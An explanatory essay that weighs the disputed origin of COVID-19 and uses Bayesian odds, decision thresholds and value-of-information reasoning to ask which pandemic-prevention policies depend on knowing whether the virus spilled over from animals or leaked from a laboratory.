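# Weighing a rare but catastrophic biological risk when the origin of an outbreak is disputed

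## The question and the disputed case

Preparing for pandemics means spending money and accepting restrictions now to make a rare disaster less likely or less deadly. Which measures are worthwhile depends partly on how pandemics start, and there are two main hypotheses. Natural spillover, also called zoonotic origin, is the passage of a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) from animals to people with no research involved. Laboratory origin means that an outbreak began with a research-related accident, whether researchers had collected the pathogen, cultured it or modified it. People worried about spillover will want to monitor wildlife farms and live-animal markets, while those worried about laboratories will want stricter safety rules and perhaps a ban on some experiments.

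COVID-19 forces that choice while the origin of the virus that causes it, SARS-CoV-2, is still disputed. Countries reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) between December 2019 and May 2023. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) estimates that the true toll was at least 20 million deaths and the economic loss at least 11 to 16 trillion dollars. Nobody has shown how the virus first reached people, but funders are already spending money to reduce the risk of another pandemic. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. That is roughly one dollar for every 22,000 that the pandemic cost, on the lower estimate. The ratio does not settle whether the fund should be larger, because that depends on how likely another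 pandemic is and how much the projects would reduce the danger.

People disagree about whether the origin matters for such decisions. The newspaper commentary *Forget about COVID-19's origins* (Vora, 2026) called the partisan fight a waste of time and money that undermines the common goal of prevention. But WHO's expert assessment states that understanding how this pandemic began will help to prevent others. The disagreement arises partly because people treat several questions as one.

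### Three questions under one heading

The question of what caused this outbreak is about one event, in or near the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019. It has a true answer even if no one ever learns it.

The likelihood of another outbreak from an animal spillover or from a laboratory accident is a rate, and COVID-19 is a single entry in the longer record of such events. If the virus were proven to have come from a farmed animal, laboratories would still have accidents, and the estimated risk of an outbreak from one would fall somewhat but not to zero. Proof of a leak would likewise leave the animal trade as dangerous as before.

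People who agree on a forecast can still disagree about what should be done, because that also depends on what each measure costs, how well it works and what it prevents people from doing. For example, an experiment that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic may also help someone design a vaccine.

The virologist Jesse Bloom separated the question of origin from the question of reducing risk in an email to the American broadcaster NPR, cited in Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). He wanted investigators to keep studying the origin with an open mind, and governments to reduce the risks of both research-related and zoonotic outbreaks in the meantime.

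### Numbers for belief and for harm

Credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. A doctor who knows that seven in ten patients with a certain rash have measles, and knows nothing else about the next patient with that rash, should have a credence of 0.7 that the patient has measles. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of a claim's probability to its rival's, here 0.7 to 0.3, or 7 to 3.

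Suppose a fever breaks out in a town with a laboratory, and that among earlier outbreaks of similar fevers, four began with animals for every one that began with research. The odds of a laboratory origin are then 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. These are the prior odds, the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before we count the evidence from this outbreak.

Investigators then learn that the first patient worked in the laboratory. What matters is how probable that fact would be under each hypothesis. Say that it would hold in 60% of laboratory-origin outbreaks and, since the laboratory employs few of the townspeople, in only 5% of natural ones. Dividing 60 by 5 gives a likelihood ratio of 12, which statisticians also call a Bayes factor: the evidence is twelve times more probable if the outbreak came from the laboratory. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior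 odds:

1/4 × 12 = 3, or 3 to 1 for a laboratory origin.

The resulting credence is 0.75. Using the likelihood ratio of twelve without the prior odds would give about 0.92, and ignoring the patient's job would leave the credence at 0.2.

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its damage, summed over the outcomes. A hypothetical country has, each year, a 9.9% chance of an outbreak that kills 1,000 people, a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million, and no outbreak deaths otherwise. The ordinary outbreak contributes 99 expected deaths a year and the pandemic contributes 1,000, so more than nine-tenths of the expected harm comes from an event that most generations would never see. If the true chance of the pandemic were 0.2%, the total would nearly double, but telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take centuries of records.

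Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are well established. Two motor insurers with the same accident records will set similar premiums, and they know which data would settle any difference. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. The origin of COVID-19 is much closer to deep uncertainty. One analyst might start from how often past epidemics came from animals, and another from how few cities have a laboratory that specialises in bat coronaviruses. If the first ends with a credence of 0.05 in a laboratory origin and the second with 0.9, their average is 0.475, which neither would defend. Published estimates of the odds also differ widely. Most real problems fall between risk and deep uncertainty, and a single policy decision can involve both.

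### What investigators found in Wuhan

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Chinese health officials later identified 174 people in the city who had fallen ill that year. Among those with available information, 32.8% had a link to the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market, which also sold live wild animals. Another 22.6% had a link to a different market, and 44.6% had no history of visiting any market. In other published counts, the share with a Huanan link ranges from 28% to 66%.

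How doctors picked the cases matters more than the spread. Under an early definition, a suspected case was a patient with feverish pneumonia, typical lung images, an abnormal white-cell count and no improvement after three days of antibiotics. A patient who did not meet the last criterion could still qualify through a link to the Huanan market or contact with a similar patient. Doctors using this definition would find market cases more easily than others. That cannot fully explain the cluster, though, because the mapped cases still concentrate around the market when analysts drop everyone with a known link to it. WHO's experts accepted that pattern but warned that it might partly reflect which hospitals supplied the data and where people sought treatment.

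Sources disagree even about the first patient. According to WHO, the earliest reported patient fell ill on 1 December and had a link to the market, while a case from 8 December had none. But Weissman (2026), a critic of the market analyses, says the early Chinese papers describe the earliest cases as having no link. People with mild illness would have escaped notice, so nobody can reconstruct the first weeks from these patients with much confidence.

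Chinese authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020. By the end of March they had collected samples from 457 animals in and around it and 923 samples from stalls, drains and equipment. All the animals tested negative, but 73 of the environmental samples contained genetic material from the virus. A later analysis of the same data found DNA of raccoon dogs, fox-like mammals that breeders raise for fur and that readily catch the virus, at stalls where some samples also contained a lot of virus. Susceptible animals had therefore been on sale there, but the samples don't show whether any were infected, because a sick stallholder could have contaminated the same surfaces. The sampled animals WHO lists include live rats, mice, cats and dogs, and carcasses of species such as sheep, badgers and bamboo rats, but WHO does not mention raccoon dogs.

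No one has identified an earlier source of the virus either. The closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 are bat viruses from Laos and southern China, which share 96.8% and 96.1% of its genome, too little for either to be its direct source. Researchers have published no results from the wildlife farms that supplied the market.

The case for a laboratory origin also rests on geography. Wuhan is home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, so an outbreak of a bat-related coronavirus in that city is a reason to suspect a link. China has not given WHO the staff health records and safety documents that would let outsiders check for one.

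### The verdict of WHO's advisers

In 2021 WHO appointed 27 independent experts to a new panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). After 52 meetings, SAGO published its assessment of four hypotheses on 27 June 2025.

| Hypothesis | SAGO's judgement |
|---|---|
| Natural spillover, from bats or through another animal | Best supported by the available scientific evidence |
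| Accident during field research or in a laboratory | Neither ruled out nor proven; the information needed to assess it is missing |
| Import on frozen goods | No further evidence for it since the panel's 2022 report |
| Deliberate modification in a laboratory, then an accidental release | No scientific evidence that favours it over natural mutation and recombination |

Laboratory origin, as defined above, covers both the second and fourth rows, which SAGO treated very differently. In public argument, people often fail to distinguish the two. Someone can think engineering is very unlikely and still take seriously the possibility that a researcher caught a natural virus in a cave or a laboratory.

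SAGO concluded that the market had played a significant part in early spread, but left open whether the virus first passed to people there or arrived with an infected person or animal. It gave a ranking without probabilities. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reported wide criticism that the panel had failed to break new ground. That description is fair, but the panel could find little new without access to raw data.

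On the day of publication, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, insisted that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). This is consistent with the panel, though people have quoted it as if it were a contradiction. Two rival hypotheses with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 are both still open.

On 26 February 2026, 23 of the 27 original SAGO members restated in *Nature* that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin and that certainty about when, where and how must wait for more data (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, *COVID's origins*, 2026). Three of the four absent members had objected to including the laboratory hypothesis at all, according to Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog. The blog's summary of the *Nature* article ends by naming a spillover at the Huanan market as the best inference, which goes further than SAGO's 2025 conclusion. WHO has since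 proposed 24 members for a second term running to 2028 (*Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group*, 2026).

### The White House's case for a laboratory leak

The United States government has taken the opposite side. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced federal COVID-19 information pages with the White House page *Covid 19 Origins*, which presents a laboratory leak as the true origin and credits its content to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. The page makes five assertions, which vary widely in strength.

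The first claim is that the virus has a biological characteristic not found in nature. SAGO examined the genome and found that comparable changes do arise naturally in coronaviruses. American intelligence agencies, though split on the virus's origin, had nearly all agreed that it was not genetically engineered, CTV News reported. The second claim is that all human cases stem from a single introduction, whereas earlier outbreaks had several. According to analyses that SAGO reviewed, a single introduction is highly unlikely. Even if those analyses are wrong, a single introduction could have happened under either hypothesis.

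The third assertion, that Wuhan has a major coronavirus laboratory, is the strongest of the five, and nobody disputes its location. The White House adds that the laboratory carried out gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties) at inadequate safety levels. SAGO could not check this claim. The fourth assertion is that researchers at the institute had COVID-like symptoms in the autumn of 2019. Without test results this carries little weight, because influenza causes similar symptoms and influenza-like illness rose in Wuhan generally at the end of that year.

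The last assertion, that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now if it existed, has real logic behind it, but its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose that a search would find an infected source animal nine times in ten if natural spillover had happened, and that it found none. That failure has a probability of 0.1 under natural spillover and 1 under a laboratory origin, so the likelihood ratio is ten, and the odds of a laboratory origin rise tenfold. Suppose instead that the search missed the relevant farms and had only one chance in ten of succeeding. The probabilities are then 0.9 and 1, and the failure multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. What is known of the sampling in Wuhan is closer to the second case, since no results from the supplying farms have been published. Precedent gives the White House's assertion a little support, because Chinese investigators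 found infected animals at a market in Guangdong after the related SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, but they had tested the right animals there.

### The dispute at the end of 2026

The argument returned to the Senate on 29 July 2026, when a Republican-led committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases until 2022 and has long favoured an animal origin. He repeatedly declined to answer, invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination (Associated Press, 2026, *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing*). A vote to hold him in contempt of Congress followed.

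On the day of the hearing, NPR reported on scientists' views of the evidence. According to Michigan Public's text of the report, virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided than the intelligence agencies, and some of them call the evidence for an animal origin "overwhelming". Much of that confidence rests on the map of early cases and the genetic traces from the market stalls. NPR also repeated a 2022 estimate by the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, who co-wrote the main market studies. He put the chance of a coincidence, in which a laboratory leak's first cluster appeared at the market, at 1 in 10,000.

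If the one-in-ten-thousand figure is the probability of the market cluster given a leak, it is not the probability of a laboratory origin. Calculating that would also require the probability of the cluster without a leak, and the prior odds. The figure also depends on the recorded cluster showing where people first fell ill, a point on which SAGO withheld judgment. Worobey's evidence favours the market, and strongly if the case data are sound, but those data don't support a figure as extreme as one in ten thousand.

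By the autumn, the dispute had shifted to documents. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), published on 23 November by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reported a retired officer's claim that intelligence reports on the origin remained readable after officials had blacked out the sensitive passages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence maintains that it cannot release more. If the officer is right, the American government, which blames China for withholding evidence, could publish more of its own.

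## Separating what to believe from what to do

Governments can decide how to prepare for the next pandemic without settling how COVID-19 began, as long as they know which decisions the answer would change. The main decisions concern laboratory oversight, the wildlife trade, outbreak surveillance, vaccines, and blame and compensation. For each, it helps to ask whether proof of a natural or laboratory origin would change the best choice.

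### Which decisions turn on the origin

Many specialists think that few policy decisions would change if the origin of COVID-19 were known. Gallo and Jamison (2022), in *Knowing the Origins of COVID-19 Won't Change Much*, recommend three measures that they consider prudent however the virus emerged: watching for new diseases where people and wildlife meet, tightening safety in laboratories and fieldwork, and adding non-scientists to the panels that review risky experiments. Moodie and Evans (2021), in *The Origin of Covid-19 and Preventing The Next Pandemic*, reached a similar conclusion about American policy and noted that laboratory safety was already a problem before the pandemic. Koblentz (2024), in testimony to the US Senate, judged natural spillover the most likely cause and said that a laboratory origin could not be ruled out. He preferred, however, to discuss preparedness, which he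 thought inadequate for a pandemic of any origin.

Gallo and Jamison also cite the history of HIV. Scientists traced the virus to chimpanzees, but people went on living in and visiting the rainforests where it had crossed over. This doesn't show that knowing the origin was useless, because governments seldom acted on what they learned, and that may have been a mistake.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the origin does matter. In Marginal Revolution's *What Follows from Lab Leak?* (2025), he argues that a laboratory origin would reveal a danger most people had not counted, and so raise the estimated risk of another pandemic. Wastewater monitoring, libraries of vaccine designs and factories on standby would then be worth more. He also proposes an inspectorate that could visit laboratories unannounced, with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreement among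 journals to reject research done under inadequate safety conditions.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the origin can affect how valuable a measure is without affecting whether to adopt it. If wastewater monitoring saves ten dollars for every dollar spent under one origin and fifteen under the other, a government should pay for it in both cases, and only the size of the programme might differ.

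| Decision | Would proof of the origin change the choice? |
|---|---|
| Basic laboratory safety, such as training and accreditation | Hardly, since accidents happen however COVID-19 began |
| Costly limits on research, such as banning some experiments | Often |
| Monitoring wildlife farms and markets | Hardly, since animals would still carry viruses |
| Closing down parts of the wildlife trade | Sometimes |
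| Surveillance for new outbreaks | Not whether to have it, though perhaps where to concentrate it |
| Vaccine libraries and standby factories | No, though it might change how much to spend |
| Blame and compensation for starting the pandemic | Yes, entirely |

The wildlife trade is the hardest of these to place. Rabitz, in *Why do the origins of the coronavirus matter*, gives the usual division, in which a natural origin points towards biodiversity and trade policy and a leak points towards regulating biomedical research. Galster (2021), in *Whatever your thoughts on the origin of Covid*, argued that every account of the origin leads to limits on the trade, since in each of them people had tampered with wildlife. This overstates the case, because closing a market does nothing about a researcher who collects bat samples in a cave. The trade would still be dangerous after a proven leak, but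 how far to restrict it is less clear. Closing farms deprives families of their living, so the origin can decide whether stricter limits are justified.

The usefulness of knowing an outbreak's origin also depends on when we learn it. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s why you should care about the coronavirus lab leak theory* (2021) argued that pinpointing a source helps people respond quickly in an outbreak's early days. In January 2020, officials in Wuhan could have used the answer to decide whether to trace animals or laboratory staff. Nobody can make that choice now, so the answer's remaining use is in preventing another pandemic.

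### How confident one has to be

Suppose a government must choose between strict and light oversight of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The invented losses below combine the burden of the rules, including the useful research they prevent, with the harm expected from future outbreaks.

| | Laboratory origin | Natural spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Strict oversight | 40 | 25 |
| Light oversight | 100 | 10 |

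The origin of a past outbreak affects future losses because a proven leak would be evidence that such accidents are more dangerous than people had assumed. If the virus leaked, strict rules still leave a loss of 40 because they would not prevent every accident. If it came from animals, strict rules mostly slow research, and light oversight does better.

Let *p* be the credence in a laboratory origin. The expected losses are:

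Strict oversight: 40*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 + 15*p*

Light oversight: 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 90*p*

The two expected losses are equal when 15 = 75*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2. This is the decision threshold, the credence at which the better choice switches from one action to another. Above 0.2, strict oversight has the smaller expected loss. At a credence of 0.3, the losses are 29.5 for strict oversight and 37 for light, so strict oversight is still the better choice for a minister who thinks natural spillover is more than twice as likely as a leak.

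Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give Pauker and Kassirer's threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Here the treatment is strict oversight, which saves 60 units if the origin was a laboratory and wastes 15 if it was natural, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 60/15), or 0.2 again. People who ask only whether a leak is more likely than not are using a threshold of 0.5, which is right only when *B* and *H* are equal.

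The formula also applies to Tabarrok's case for safer laboratories. He compares the cost of COVID-19, in the tens of trillions of dollars, with the much smaller cost of upgrading laboratories and improving monitoring. A fairer comparison would use only the expected harm that the upgrades would prevent, which is much less than the full cost of the pandemic. But if even that came to 99 times what the upgrades would waste after a natural origin, the threshold would be 0.01, and most people who favour a natural origin would have reason to support the upgrades too. When a measure is that cheap for what it achieves, the origin hardly matters to the decision, so Tabarrok's position is closer to Gallo and Jamison's than he seems to think.

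A threshold can make it unnecessary to settle some disputes over probability. Analysts with credences of 0.3 and 0.9 in a laboratory origin in Wuhan disagree sharply, but given these losses they should vote for the same rules. Credences of 0.05 and 0.9 would lead to different votes, and analysts who cannot narrow that gap need some other rule for choosing. The losses are open to dispute as well. If light oversight after a laboratory origin meant a loss of 55 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 0.5. Officials who seem to disagree about the origin of a virus may actually disagree about the burden of regulation.

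### What the answer would be worth

The value of information is how much the expected result would improve if a question were answered before acting. With a credence of 0.3 and no further evidence, the government chooses strict oversight and expects to lose 29.5 units. If it could learn the origin first, it would choose strict oversight after a leak, losing 40, and light oversight after natural spillover, losing 10. Before hearing the answer it would therefore expect to lose

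0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19.

The difference, 10.5 units, is the value of learning the origin. All of it comes from the 0.7 probability that the origin is natural, in which case the government would avoid losing 15 units to needless strictness. Proof of a leak would not change the choice the government had already made.

Health economists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, advise comparing the value of research with its cost. The value of perfect information is the most a study could be worth, because real studies reduce uncertainty without removing it. An inquiry that had a one-in-four chance of settling the origin, and would otherwise reveal nothing, would be worth about 2.6 units at a credence of 0.3.

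Suppose that getting a complete answer adds 3 units of loss. With these losses, it is worth getting only at credences between 0.05 and 0.8, because outside that range it is too unlikely to change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer similarly advise doctors to withhold treatment when the disease is improbable enough, treat without testing when it is probable enough, and test only in between.

Waiting for an answer also has disadvantages. Fenwick and colleagues discuss health services that must decide whether to adopt a treatment on thin evidence, and they weigh the gain from better evidence against what patients lose in the meantime. China still withholds the records that might settle the outbreak's origin, so a government that postponed its laboratory rules until the origin was settled could wait indefinitely. It can instead adopt strict rules now and relax them if the evidence starts to favour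 an animal origin. The same approach is riskier with new buildings, because the money spent on them can't be recovered if the evidence changes.

For surveillance the answer is worth much less. Suppose that these are the losses with and without a network to detect new outbreaks:

| | Laboratory origin | Natural spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Build the network | 50 | 30 |
| Do without it | 90 | 60 |

Building the network is better in both columns, so it is better at every credence. Learning the origin would change the expected loss but not the choice, so it has no value for this decision. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction for epidemic modelling in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*. An uncertainty has value-of-information importance when it affects which intervention is most effective, regardless of its effect on the outcome. They sorted 17 rounds of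 American COVID-19 projections by purpose, and six compared interventions under differing assumptions. Eight others varied only the uncertainties, which helps show how bad an epidemic might get but not which response is best.

Finding an outbreak's origin may be worthwhile even if it does not help with surveillance. The same investigation could inform several decisions, and Gallo and Jamison accept that knowing the origin would add to scientific understanding and might calm the political argument.

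### Blame and compensation

An accusation that a laboratory started the pandemic is false if the virus came from an animal. Suppose accusing an innocent institute is four times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty one. *B*/*H* is then one quarter, and the threshold for an accusation is 0.8. On these numbers, a credence of 0.3 is enough to justify strict rules for every laboratory but far too low to justify accusing one of them. People will choose different numbers, but an accusation should usually require a higher credence than regulation, because it puts a severe penalty on a few people while regulation spreads a moderate burden over many.

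The one large US court award against China over COVID is for hoarding protective equipment, so it would be no stronger if the virus had leaked from a lab. Plaintiffs have filed almost 30 COVID-related suits against China and Chinese entities since 2020, and courts have dismissed many of them, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China*. In a suit by the state of Missouri, the Eighth Circuit's *The State of Missouri v. The Peoples Republic of China* (2024) held that sovereign immunity, which shields foreign states from most lawsuits, barred every claim except the one about hoarding. In March 2025, after China declined to take part, a judge awarded Missouri more than $24 billion on that claim, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* describes. Missouri may never collect the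 money, since legal scholars doubt that it can seize Chinese government property, which immunity also generally protects, Salina Post (2025) reported.

Tabarrok argues that even people convinced of a leak should not pursue blame, because blame makes those responsible defensive and leads them to obscure evidence. He prefers the practice of doctors who review mistakes openly so they can redesign their procedures. If he is right, threatening a laboratory with punishment makes it harder to find out whether it was at fault.

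### Asserting that it leaked from a laboratory

Someone who says "it leaked from a laboratory" without giving a probability has accepted the hypothesis, which means treating a probability below 1 as high enough. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk, a term that comes from Carl Hempel.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid moral judgements about such errors. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On Rudner's view, a virologist who says that the virus leaked has weighed the harm of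 a false accusation against the harm of false reassurance, perhaps without noticing.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad a mistake would be, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because the harm from a mistake depends on what people will do with the result. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same probability that it is safe could be high enough for inoculating a pet monkey and too low for a child, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which use is intended. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will therefore mislead either the vet or the doctor. Giving both of them the probability lets each decide.

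A regulator who acts when the probability of a laboratory leak reaches 0.2 and a prosecutor who needs 0.8 can both use a credence of 0.3. They can't do much with "it leaked" unless they know how sure the speaker had to be before saying so. The White House page that presents a leak as the true origin doesn't include that information, so the claim might reflect a credence of 0.6 or 0.99. The ranking published by WHO's advisers has a similar gap, since a regulator can't tell from "best supported" whether the chance of a laboratory accident is above or below 0.2.

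Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should just report probabilities. He argued that to report a probability of 0.3 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, which again requires a moral judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either. His view is stronger in practice, since reporting 0.3 when the evidence supports 0.35 will seldom change anyone's decision, while a wrong yes or no often will. But he admitted that it depends on a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. That is a serious difficulty for COVID-19, because the published estimates differ widely. An honest report would have to give the range and the reasons for it.

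Officials may also want a plain-language verdict. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate results. An adviser who has to choose between "likely" and "unlikely" must decide where to draw the line between them, and which mistake would be worse.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas replied that Jeffrey's division of labour starts too late. By the time scientists have a probability to report, they have already chosen a method and classified and interpreted the data. Any of these choices might be wrong, with consequences that the people using the result never get to consider. Her example is the regulation of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study of rats, but pathologists later re-examined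 its liver slides twice and counted different numbers of tumours. In the second review, seven experts could not all agree, so they classified the growths by majority vote. Treating doubtful growths as harmless risks leaving the public unprotected, while treating them as cancers risks needless costs for industry.

Doctors in Wuhan faced a choice of this kind when they used a link to the Huanan market to help identify early patients. This was a reasonable way to find cases quickly, and missing a few patients elsewhere may have seemed an acceptable error at the time. Any credence based on the map of those early cases depends on that choice, even if the analyst never thought about it. An analyst who decides whether to count unconfirmed reports of sick researchers makes a similar judgement. Douglas has therefore shown that a bare probability is not enough, but her argument does not make "it leaked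 from a laboratory" a better thing to say. It gives scientists a reason to publish the choices behind their probability and how much it would change if they had chosen differently.

### Counting the stakes twice

Douglas also limited the role of values. They can affect how much evidence to demand before acting, but hoping or fearing that a claim is true is not evidence for it. A leak that killed 20 million people would be terrible, but that does not make it more probable that one happened.

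Suppose an official has a credence of 0.1 in a laboratory origin. Because a leak would be so serious, the official decides to "treat it as 0.3" and chooses strict oversight. This counts the danger twice, because the loss of 100 in the table already reflects how serious a leak would be. At a credence of 0.1, strict oversight has an expected loss of 26.5 and light oversight one of 19, so the mistake raises the expected loss by 7.5 units. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine. When doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot, they count the event both as a probability and as a harm.

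Officials can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose another official has a credence of 0.3 but rounds it down to 0.1, worried that talk of a leak will damage relations with China or cut off money for useful research. That official picks light oversight and also loses 7.5 units. Gronvall (2023), in *The Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, argues both that the evidence points to the Huanan market and that the continuing debate is fuelling bad policy. Only the evidence about the market should affect the credence, so a reader could accept that the debate does harm and still think a leak fairly likely.

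People find it hard to separate what to believe from what to do, and in experiments they tend to judge severe outcomes more probable. The official who starts at 0.1 can legitimately take the danger more seriously by revising the losses. If light oversight after a laboratory origin would mean a loss of 200, and strict oversight would still limit it to 40, the threshold falls to about 0.09. Strict oversight is then the better choice at a credence of 0.1, and anyone who disagrees can see that the dispute is about the figure of 200.

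## Estimating the odds of each origin

To use a decision threshold of 0.2, an official needs a credence to compare with it. Several analysts have tried to supply one for COVID-19 by multiplying prior odds by likelihood ratios, as in the example of the town with the fever. Their serious estimates range from about 15,000 to 1 for a laboratory origin to 1,300 to 1 against it, although they worked from much the same public facts. The estimates differ because the analysts made different judgements before multiplying, and these are easiest to see by following one calculation from start to finish.

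### Hypotheses and prior odds

An analyst must first define each hypothesis specifically enough to estimate how probable a given fact would be if it were true. A laboratory origin could mean anything from a researcher infected in a bat cave to the escape of a modified virus, and those would leave different traces. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, chose a narrow version based on DEFUSE, a 2018 proposal in which the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the University of North Carolina and others asked an American defence agency to fund research on modified relatives of the SARS virus. The agency declined, but Weissman's laboratory hypothesis is that similar work went ahead anyway and that a virus escaped from it. He compares this with natural spillover of any kind, anywhere.

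A narrow hypothesis gives more definite predictions, so it gains more when they come true, but it starts with a lower probability because more things must have happened. The risk is that an analyst who already knows what the virus looks like will choose the version that fits it best. Weissman chose his hypothesis after seeing both the virus and the proposal, so his conclusion depends heavily on whether his prior odds fairly reflect the chance, as of 2018, that this project would continue and produce a dangerous virus.

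Prior odds must also leave out the disputed event. An analyst who counted COVID-19 as a natural pandemic when working out how common natural pandemics are would have assumed the answer. Weissman counts one natural epidemic of a SARS-related virus in the 20 years before 2019, which was SARS itself, and so puts the chance of another at 1 in 20 for the year. For the laboratory he multiplies three rough guesses: 0.8 that the research went ahead, 0.1 that it produced a virus able to spread quickly among people, and 0.1 that such a virus escaped within the year. The product is 1 in 125, and he uses 1 in 140. The prior odds of a laboratory origin are then

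(1/140) ÷ (1/20) = 1/7.

Weissman counts only SARS-related viruses, which is why the prior odds of a laboratory origin are 1 to 7, higher than the number of diseases that come from animals might suggest. Counting every new pathogen would raise the natural rate about tenfold and lower the prior odds to about 1 to 70. But the analyst would then have to treat the pathogen being SARS-related as evidence, and that would be about ten times more probable if the source was a project that studied only SARS-related viruses. Both methods give the same odds, as long as the analyst uses that fact only once.

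### Weissman's five factors

Weissman then applies five likelihood ratios, and the table shows how the odds grow with each one. The last column is for the final step, which averages over uncertain priors.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Running odds of a laboratory origin | After averaging over priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (prior odds) | | 1 to 7 | |
| First outbreak in Wuhan | 80 | 11 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
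| No animal host found | 3.5 | 40 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Virus well adapted to people from the start | 3 | 120 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| A genome feature that helps the virus spread | 3 | 360 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| A genome pattern that has no effect on spread | 3 | about 1,100 to 1 | 85 to 1 |

The location of the first outbreak, Wuhan, accounts for most of the shift in Weissman's odds toward a lab origin. He puts the chance that the first outbreak would be in Wuhan at 0.8 if the virus escaped from this particular project, and at 0.01 if it came from animals. The second figure is low because the city holds about 1% of the urban population of the countries where such viruses circulate and lies more than 1,000 kilometres from the bats that carry the virus's closest relatives.

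Weissman bases the factor for the missing host on other coronaviruses. Scientists have identified probable intermediate hosts for five of the seven others that infect people, so he reasons that a natural source would stay hidden at most two times in seven, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ (2/7), or 3.5. But this comparison is loose. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* cites the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016, which infected almost 30,000 people and whose animal source nobody has found, and the 2009 influenza pandemic, whose source took seven years to trace. Given these cases and the missing results from the Huanan market's suppliers, the right factor is nearer to 1 than to 3.5.

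The factor for adaptation is based on how slowly the virus changed during its first months in people. It changed faster after it passed from people to mink and deer, and Weissman takes this as a sign that it had already adapted to human cells before the first known cases. Others deny that there was any burst of mutations in mink and deer. Several published comparisons support Weissman, but he admits that nobody knows how a virus from a laboratory would behave in this respect. He sets the ratio at 3 by judgement.

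Weissman assigns each of the two genomic features a factor of only 3 in favor of a laboratory origin, although supporters of that origin often treat the genome as their best evidence. The first feature helps the virus spread and appears in none of its known close relatives. Weissman counts four natural spillovers of SARS-related viruses into other mammals, and the virus did not acquire the feature in any of them. A standard rule for estimating a probability from no successes in four tries gives 1 in 6. He compares that with 1 in 2 for a laboratory origin, which produces the factor of 3.

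The second feature is a pattern that is rare among natural coronaviruses and resembles one in the DEFUSE drafts. Taken at face value, its rarity would give a factor of more than 20. Hensel (2025), who favours a natural origin, argued that the genome around the pattern matches that of natural relatives, so the pattern could have arisen by accident when natural viruses exchanged material. Weissman partly accepts this. On the assumptions least favourable to his case, he puts the chance of the pattern at about 20% under a natural origin and 60% under a laboratory one, which gives his factor of 3. A reader who agrees entirely with Hensel can set the factor to 1, which lowers the total to 360 to 1.

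### Counting each fact once

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one is conditional on the evidence already counted. SARS, for instance, crossed to people several times, while Weissman believes that the COVID-19 virus crossed once. He does not count this difference separately, because repeated crossings would have made an animal host easier to find, and he has already counted the failure to find one. The genome feature that helps the virus spread raises a similar problem. A virus without it might never have caused a pandemic, so nobody would be asking where it came from. Comparing the COVID-19 virus with the thousands of harmless bat viruses that lack the feature would therefore exaggerate the feature's weight as evidence.

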